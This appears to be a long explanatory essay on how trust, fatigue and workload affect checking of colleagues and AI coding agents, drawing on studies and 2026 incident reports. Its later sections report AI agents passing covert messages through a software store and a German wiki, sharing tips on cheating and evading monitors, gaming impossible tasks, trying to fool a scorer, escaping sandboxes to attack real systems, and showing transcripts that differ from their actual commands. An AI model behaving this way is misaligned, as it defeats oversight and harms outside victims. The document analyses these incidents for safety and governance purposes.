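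Each group then played a game in which every member chose a level of effort, and earnings depended on a member's own effort and the lowest effort in the group. Login security has the same structure if one careless engineer can undo the work of seven careful ones. Groups with low cohesion usually fell quickly to the lowest possible effort, while those with high cohesion typically did much better. The researchers found the same pattern in a preregistered replication. Their statistical model implies that the least cohesive groups almost always end at the minimum effort and the most cohesive groups almost never do. It would take large financial incentives to match the effort expected of a highly cohesive group.

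In an exploratory analysis, Gächter and colleagues found that cohesion raised effort mostly through players' beliefs about what the others would do. A player who expects her friends to choose high effort can safely choose it too. Generosity did not seem to be the main reason the friends worked harder.

However, the game does not test how close groups deal with temptation, because when everyone else works hard, a player does best by working hard too. The engineer who merged his change on Friday night, by contrast, got his weekend back. The game as described also gave players no way to punish each other. The groups differed in many ways besides closeness, and the researchers caution that their results are correlations. Still, the results do show that a manager who sees few sanctions in a close team should not assume that the team is ignoring breaches.

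### Closeness and trust can have different effects

Most of these studies measured ties, not trust. The players' beliefs in Gächter and colleagues' game are the closest to trust, because they are expectations about what the other players will do.

A witness may do nothing about a breach because she trusts the offender or merely because she is fond of him. The trusting witness believes his explanation that the unreviewed change was urgent and expects him to ask for a review next time. The fond witness thinks he will probably do it again but keeps quiet because she doesn't want to lose a friend. A second unreviewed merge may persuade the trusting witness to act, because it contradicts what she believed, but it should have less effect on the fond witness, who already expected it.

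People can also trust colleagues they aren't close to. An engineer might expect excellent work from a teammate in another country whom she has met only twice. If he broke a rule, she would be surprised, but she would have little friendship to lose by reporting it. A developer therefore can't conclude from a high trust score that its teams will excuse breaches by friends.

### What decides whether closeness helps

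The findings fit together better if one counts the offender's and the bystanders' ties separately. Return to the witness in the team of eight, who gains 1 and pays 3 if she acts. Let *s* be how close the team is. Suppose acting also costs her 3*s* in damage to her friendship with the offender. Each of the six bystanders can thank her, which is worth *s* to her, blame her, which costs her *s*, or say nothing. If *m* is the number who thank her minus the number who blame her, her net gain from acting is

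1 − 3 + s(m − 3)

Closeness makes her more willing to act when *m* is above 3 and less willing when it is below 3. If five bystanders thank her and one blames her, *m* is 4, and she acts once *s* exceeds 2. If four thank her and two blame her, *m* is 2, and a closer team makes her less likely to act. These figures are invented, and a real witness would be guessing at *m*, but they show how two equally close teams can treat the same breach in opposite ways, and why a majority in favour of the rule may not be enough to make a witness act.

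Closeness should therefore weaken sanctions most when the offender is well liked, the evidence leaves room for excuses and the damage falls on people outside the group. This may describe professionals who fail to report a colleague. It could also describe a developer's engineers when a skipped review mainly endangers customers, since reporting a teammate would end a friendship and forgiving the breach does the team little harm. Closeness should strengthen sanctions when the breach hurts the team itself, everyone can see who did it and members expect to be thanked for objecting, as in Barker's factory.

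Developers can change some of these conditions without making teams less friendly. If the code system automatically suspends merging rights after an unreviewed change, no teammate has to decide whether to punish a friend. The rule does not cover breaches that take judgement to identify, such as a careless review. Dealing with those still depends on whether a colleague is willing to speak up, and on what she expects the others to think of her if she does.

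## Whether people who trust AI agents check them less

Most of the social reasons for going easy on a colleague don't apply to an AI agent, but an older concern, automation complacency, does. Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators used the term to mean that people watch a reliable machine less and then miss its failures. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that experts show it as well as novices.

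Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling someone complacent means little without a standard for how often they should check. A pilot who checks a very reliable gauge once a minute will miss some ten-second faults even if she divides her attention perfectly. Several studies from 2026 instead counted what people missed, by planting faults or checking the agent's work independently.

### What users say makes them check less

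People who use agents at work give trust as one reason for checking less, but more of them mention the stakes. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 30.8% said they review changes step by step. Many gave more than one answer: 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance.

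Some people are more careful than others when they let an agent run. One interviewee did it for unit tests inside a single directory, where a mistake would do little damage, while another just hoped for the best.

About 70% of respondents said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky, while 32% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. Limits on possible damage also influenced more people's decisions about what to permit than trust did. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82.2% were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment, while 57.0% were more willing when they trusted the tool or its vendor.

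In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes reduce or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. One interviewee said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." The same person described facing a three-hour deadline and deciding to read nothing, test the result and ship it. The deadline seems to have led them to skip the review despite their doubts.

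In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report similar accounts from 12 regular users of generative AI. Their checking depended on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they were in a hurry, or that the task wasn't worth the effort.

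All of this is self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, partly through social media. Their respondents may also overestimate how careful they are. About 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Usage records avoid some of these problems. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

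Anthropic attributes the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions to a change in how people supervise agents, though the first suggests more trust and the second less. New users see a prompt before every action and can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they turn the prompts off, they let the agent work and stop it mainly by interrupting when something goes wrong.

A rough calculation suggests that the switch to auto-approval doesn't fully explain why experienced users interrupt agents more often. Suppose experience changed only how often people use auto-approval, and all sessions had the same number of steps. Interruptions could then rise from 5% to 9% of steps only if users interrupted 1% of steps in sessions with approval prompts and 21% in sessions without them. A gap that wide is implausible. Experienced users probably interrupt more readily in at least one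 kind of session, which doesn't fit the idea that they have simply stopped watching the agent. They may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction.

Whether interrupting an agent works as well as answering its prompts depends on the action. Refusing a prompt stops an action before it happens, while an interruption usually comes after the action has started. The delay matters little if the agent is editing a file that the user can restore, but it matters a great deal if the agent is deleting a database. Interrupting also works only while someone is watching.

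Auto-approval is a poor measure of trust because it depends on settings. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, attributes the gradual rise in auto-approval to steadily growing trust. It adds that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have adjusted it to suit them as they learned how it worked. People still using an agent after 750 sessions may also have liked it better from the start than those who stopped using it.

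The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans started in auto mode from 14 August. In auto mode, an automated classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Users who keep the default now approve far fewer actions by hand, whether or not they trust the agent.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found that users were far from passive. They interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts, for example by objecting to what it had done. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code. But pushing back shows only that a user has an opinion about the result, and a user who objects to the colour of a button may still miss a security hole.

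People can also set rules in advance instead of approving each step, but this can go wrong too. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked fewer actions that went too far than case-by-case approval or automated review did. When participants could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was about to act. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

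### What people catch when there is something to find

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This could be the right rate, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if only three were dangerous. To find out whether people would catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know the study was about their approvals, and approving the command did no harm.

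Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and let 116 through. The testers caught only six of those 116, so adding human approval to auto mode's classifier would have raised the total blocked from 89% to just under 90%. If these results carry over to real work, a user who switches from manual approval to auto mode monitors less but has more dangerous commands blocked.

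Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the comparison leaves out how often the classifier would block a harmless command. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose company's data is at risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Dissanayake and colleagues looked more closely at how people miss errors. In their laboratory study, 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a defect that the check didn't catch. In one billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had told participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

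Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the code again or asking the agent to review its own work. But many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. For example, a billing test had to include a refund to reveal the fault, so rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily have revealed it. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but didn't recognise it in five of those.

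In 79% of the cases where participants missed the defect, they still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study did not measure how much they trusted the agent, so their confidence may have come from that trust or from a belief that they had tested the code well. Participants who knew more Python fixed more defects, but those with more experience of agents did no better than the others.

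People can misplace their confidence even when they can see the agent's full record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web and logs its steps. In the first, participants asked it how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it. Only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, but decided to trust it anyway.

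The second study compared different summaries of the agent's log. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants who saw a flowchart of its steps recognised the error 39% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable, but an agent can visit the right pages and still copy down the wrong price. The tasks differed between the summaries, so harder tasks may explain part of the gap.

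The researchers then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface. In the third study, participants took about 230 seconds to spot an error with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary log. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new interface and 73% with the log. But when they wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the log. The new interface seems to have made people more confident in their judgements without making them much more accurate. The study had 12 participants, all employees of one large technology firm, so these results are only early indications.

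### When there are more changes than anyone can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

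By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated reviewer examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

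The engineers reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89), because the number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the share they reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The fall in that share is therefore not enough to show that they had become complacent.

The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while the number of pull requests they approved without comment roughly doubled.

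This looks like what happens when people have time for a fixed number of careful reviews and approve much of the rest, as in the earlier example of the engineer with four hours for reviewing. If growing trust had been the main cause, each reviewer would probably have written fewer comments than before, but the number stayed the same. However, He and colleagues did not measure trust, and a reviewer who approved a change without commenting may still have read it carefully. Trust may also have affected which changes reviewers looked at closely and how willing the company was to rely on automated review.

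Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describe the same pressure. They blame it on larger and more numerous changes, demands to be productive, and programmers who take too little care of their own AI-assisted code. The study reports that this can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Skipping review can also be company policy, as at the software company StrongDM, whose agent files include an instruction that people must not review the code. An engineer there would have no part in checking the code even if they distrusted it.

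*From Delegation to Action Approval* reports a survey in which developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents and handle their interruptions were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. Heavy supervision may wear developers down until they approve code they can't follow. But not understanding the code an agent writes could also make the agent harder to supervise.

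The same survey included a question about what would make developers give agents more autonomy. About two-thirds of the responses mentioned reliability, and 59% mentioned the ability to limit, observe or undo an agent's actions. Such controls give people less reason to watch an agent, even if they trust it no more than before.

### Separating trust from fatigue and deadlines

Trust should depend on the agent, growing when it does well, falling when it fails, and lasting overnight. Fatigue should build up with the number of requests, whichever agent sends them, and ease after a break. A deadline can reduce checking immediately, even for an agent that the user distrusts.

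Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its permission requests. Their level of trust in the agent would not by itself explain this difference. The burden of reviewing is probably part of the explanation, because a plan arrives once, in readable language, before the work begins, whereas commands may arrive by the dozen while the user is doing something else. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted.

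The paid testers give clearer evidence of a decline. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's figures suggest fatigue, but trust could produce the same decline, since fifty harmless requests are some evidence that the next one will be harmless. Testers who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been more likely to reach 50, which could explain some of the decline. Even early on, when the session had given testers little reason to trust the agent or grow tired, they missed about 83% of dangerous commands. Most of the failure therefore needs another explanation, such as low stakes or an existing habit of clicking through prompts.

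Trust may explain more of what happened after visible failures in Dissanayake and colleagues' laboratory study. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. One short task is unlikely to have tired them enough to explain the drop, and they had the same amount of time available. Perhaps a single success made the agent seem reliable again, although one success is weak evidence of reliability.

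That result is uncertain because only six people had the correct task in between. Across the whole study, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before seeing an obvious failure and 40% afterwards.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals in an agent's records as a stable preference, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. For the same reason, approval logs are weak evidence of trust.

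Trust seems to play a limited role. It helps people decide which agents and tasks to watch less closely, and some of them say so. At the company He and colleagues studied, the volume of requests and changes explains thin reviews better than trust does. Deadlines can also lead people to proceed despite their doubts.

### Whether checking falls faster than faults do

Checking less does no harm if faults become rare enough to make up for it. Suppose a share *e* of an agent's changes contain a fault, people read a share *r* of the changes, and they catch a share *c* of the faults in what they read. If they choose what to read at random, the share of all changes with an undetected fault is

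*e*(1 − *rc*)

At He and colleagues' company, *r* fell from 0.89 to 0.68. The fall in the fault rate needed to keep undetected faults per change constant depends heavily on how good the reviewers are:

| Share of faults reviewers catch in what they read | Share of faults undetected when people read 89% | Share undetected when people read 68% | Fall in the fault rate needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
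| 90% | 20% | 39% | 49% |
| 50% | 56% | 66% | 16% |
| 14% | 88% | 90% | 3% |

How much a company loses when its reviewers read less depends on how many problems they catch when they do read. If people catch only one dangerous command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, helping them catch more would do far more good than getting them to read as much as they used to.

The calculation leaves out automated reviewers, which may catch some of what people miss, and it assumes that reading quality stays the same. It also covers only faults per change. With 3.1 times as many changes, total undetected faults would rise unless the fault rate fell much further.

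A study by He and colleagues comes closest to measuring both human checking and errors in ordinary work. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell by about a quarter, while the share that reversed an earlier change declined only slightly. After merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. People therefore checked less, but the visible signs of error did not get worse.

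This is reassuring about sudden, obvious damage but less so about slower damage. Reversals miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. They also depend on somebody noticing the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. The fault counts in Edmondson's hospital units were ambiguous for much the same reason.

Other studies show how poorly the amount of human checking can track the faults that remain.

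| Comparison | Human checking | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues: second round of tasks compared with the first | Checks beyond the compulsory one in 91% of silent-defect tasks, compared with 92% | Participants left 49% of silent defects unfixed, compared with 72% |
| *SWE-chat*: sessions where the agent wrote all the code compared with those where a person did | Users pushed back about equally often | 0.47 vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 |
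| Anthropic: flagged sessions in auto mode compared with manual approval | A classifier reviewed the actions instead of the user | Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of sessions, compared with 6.3% |

In the laboratory, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done before they began the second round. Their confidence barely changed, and they checked about as often as in the first round, but they chose better tests and interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

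The *SWE-chat* figures don't show that lax supervision caused the extra vulnerabilities, because the agent may write less secure code to begin with, or people may give it different kinds of projects. But a user who relies on the agent for all the code would need to look harder for security faults to end up with equally secure code, and pushing back at the usual rate evidently wasn't enough.

The Anthropic comparison is weak evidence that auto mode made the work safer. It covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and a model graded the harm in them. Users also chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison still counts against assuming that sessions with more human approvals are safer.

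## How AI developers rely on trust in their staff, partners and agents

The companies that build agents also use them heavily. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic put the share for May at over 80%. It also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but it used its own models to make the ratings, so anyone who relies on that figure is trusting Claude to judge its own role.

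Agents produce more records than people can read. When Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models in 2026, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. Reading one transcript a second, nonstop, would take a person about 15 years. Developers therefore have to choose what to check, and the incidents of 2026 exposed several things they had trusted without checking.

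### What staff can see and use

A company trusts its staff whenever it gives them access they could misuse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a security drive that began in early April. Fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Standing access is permission that stays on whether or not the holder currently needs it. The company's computing clusters also block outgoing traffic by default, and Anthropic records more of what happens on its machines.

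Suppose the engineer from the earlier examples can access the weights at any time without asking. If she copies them, the company will find out only if a log records it and somebody reads the log. If she has to request access each time, a colleague can ask why before she gets it. Requiring a request doesn't imply that anyone suspects her, just as requiring a second reader for login changes doesn't.

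OpenAI seems to have relied more on the good faith of its staff. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, drawing on five people familiar with the matter, reports that anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, citing Reuters, adds that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access, and that the shared code store does not contain model weights.

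In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he had also asked an AI tool meant for employees which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If that is true, someone would have had to notice what he was asking in order to stop him, because access rules allowed him to use the tool.

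The people who complained about OpenAI's security mostly blamed haste. After talking with top leaders and the board, some believed that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, OpenAI would have left its code open even if its leaders had trusted nobody, because closing it would have slowed the research. These critics disagreed with management, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. One source said that in August the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

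### Which agents the companies watched

OpenAI and Anthropic both watched their coding agents more closely than the agents they were training or testing. OpenAI monitors chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face breach that this monitoring had focused on internal coding and not on research workloads. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents and automatically reviewed changes to infrastructure code, but it concedes that its security drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

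Developers have a reasonable case for watching coding agents first, since these agents work on systems the company depends on. Tests of hacking skills, by contrast, take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent should be able to damage only fictional targets. Developers also switch off many safeguards for these tests to see what the model could do without them, so the tests are only as safe as the sandbox. The companies trusted the sandbox and, in Anthropic's case, the contractor that built it, though they didn't trust the agents being tested.

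The table covers the main incidents that the companies or others made public in 2026. The dates come from the companies' own reports, except in two cases. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) is the source for the wiki case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* is the source for the September case, whose details are allegations, untested in court, from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI in November.

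| Incident and date | When the developer learned of it | Who noticed first | What people had assumed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks real systems during a test, January | August | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for an outside review | That the contractor's test environment had no internet access |
| Three other Claude models attack real systems during tests, from April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review it began after OpenAI disclosed its own breach | The same |
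| OpenAI agents leave each other messages in a shared software store, from 12 May | Around 26 May, although the leaders responsible for incidents did not see its significance in early July | An internal OpenAI team | That agents in separate runs could not communicate |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki as a message board, for about two months | OpenAI has not said; unnamed employees said they had known for weeks | Unclear; the wiki's moderators were deleting pages in June | Unclear |
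| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | That the repaired sandbox would keep agents off the internet |
| An OpenAI agent in training reaches an outside chatbot, 20 September | Within minutes | OpenAI | Unclear; nothing stopped the run automatically |

The table is far from complete. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. The suit cites cases involving Australian government websites and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others. IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies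 systematic neglect and argues that the suit singles out one company for a risk that all large developers face.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and the agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them, which OpenAI sets out in its report:

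- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to one of the hacking tests. They found that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the store, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

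Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, 55 days after the internal team first saw the message board.

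OpenAI therefore did monitor its agents with some success, but it was weaker at sanctioning them. Staff learned of the message board by the end of May and again in late June, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were not aware of the board or its significance.

OpenAI's account of 27 June gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. The on-call staff may have trusted the sandbox, wanted to save an expensive test or not understood what they had found, and any of these would have led to the same decision.

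The responders needed very little doubt to justify stopping the test. Suppose stopping a test does harm *k* and prevents a break-in that would otherwise happen with probability *p* and do harm *H*. Stopping does less expected harm when *p* is above *k*/*H*. If a break-in would do 200 times as much harm as losing the test, that threshold is 0.5%, so even a responder who was 99% sure of the sandbox should have stopped the test.

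The restart in July is just as ambiguous. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding that agents controlled part of its infrastructure. It may have been in a hurry or trusted the repair. The repair closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, but the agents found another way out within a day or so.

OpenAI had also assumed that its agents could do the tasks it gave them. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) have not been solved by any model, and some of them may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The assumption looks like a plain error, since nobody gains from running impossible tests, although checking hundreds of difficult tasks would have taken time.

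### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research, on terms that OpenAI set. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and around 700 agents joined the attack.

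METR also found that the agents expected more checking than there was. Many had an impossible task and tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. The agents then spent days looking for ways to fool the check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy.

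The people in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiments behaved better because they expected a check, but these agents tried to defeat the check. A developer therefore can't assume that the prospect of a check will make agents behave.

Some of the evidence was unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, some of the commands shown differed from those the agent had actually run, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded what the agents appeared to submit, but a reviewer who trusted those logs would still have been misled.

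METR had to take some things on trust as well. Because there were so many long transcripts, METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its remit also did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report.

### A sandbox that nobody tested

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises run with Irregular, a contractor that builds test environments. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. While searching for their fictional targets, the models found real companies and attacked them.

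In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a company's database and accessed several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The public registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only when it reviewed the transcripts. The two victims Anthropic initially reached had noticed nothing.

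The missing check is better explained by trust or inattention than by the work involved. Reading every transcript takes a lot of work, but somebody could have tried to open a website from inside the sandbox before the tests began. Anthropic accepts that validating the internet connections beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Anthropic may have trusted Irregular to seal the sandbox, and Irregular may have thought that Anthropic wanted it open, or neither may have thought about it. The word "misunderstanding" could describe any of these possibilities.

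Such a check is easier to overlook with two organisations than with one, because each can treat the other's involvement as a safeguard. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone had collected the network logs of these tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He complained that Anthropic had not answered a similar question he had asked in an earlier letter.

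Anthropic says that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts. Seven runs were involved in the four incidents. If reviewers pick a share *s* of all transcripts at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the seven is

1 − (1 − *s*)⁷

That is about 7% for a sample of 1% and 52% for a sample of 10%. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate how often agents make common mistakes, but a poor way to find a handful of disasters among 141,000 test runs, the number Anthropic examined in July. Even that review missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January, which Anthropic found only in August.

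From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on contractors' chats with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic may have trusted the contractors, wanted to save money or failed to notice the gap. Even if it trusted them, it would still have had reason to run the filters, because nobody could vouch for 133 million chats.

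### Taking an agent's word

The clearest case of trust in an agent came when Anthropic tried to explain the attacks. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. Anthropic later compared what Mythos 5 wrote with how it behaved when researchers replayed parts of the run and changed the evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

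Anthropic now thinks that its models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It writes that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also attributes the mistake to wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, and trusting the model's word was faster than testing it.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the attacks. Those that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitoring a chain of thought may also become less useful as models change. Nolan reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, found a substantial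 decline in how much the model's reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour.

People sometimes trusted automated monitors too little. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward on practice tasks. Automated checks flag tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and a person decides what to do about them. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

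Workload probably played a part. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, and during that time it flagged more than 10% of those in use. A reviewer with a long queue might dismiss a flag because she is busy, because she trusts the colleague who wrote the task, or because earlier flags were wrong. Anthropic has responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing flags, which should help in all three cases.

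### When staff raise concerns

An engineer who notices something wrong has to trust that reporting it will do some good. According to NDTV, OpenAI staff took their worries about security to top leaders and the board, in some cases before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of them concluded that management had other priorities. The nurses in Edmondson's research reported errors when they didn't expect blame. These accounts suggest that staff also need to see someone act on their reports, or they may stop making them.

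The wiki case is more disputed. Independent researchers found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, and used it to trade tips on cheating and on hiding from human monitors. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. As Nolan reports it, that denial doesn't fully address the claim, which was about executives. But the employees are anonymous, and OpenAI has not said what it knew or when.

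The activity on the wiki stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. If the researchers are right that OpenAI employees shut the agents down, the company's internal checks eventually worked. The secrecy would then have hurt outsiders, who had no chance to look for similar activity on their own sites.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who came across strange messages in a software store while fixing something else might not qualify.

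Employees matter more when companies don't have to disclose such incidents. According to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki case. The EU's AI Act does require providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when.

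### What the companies changed

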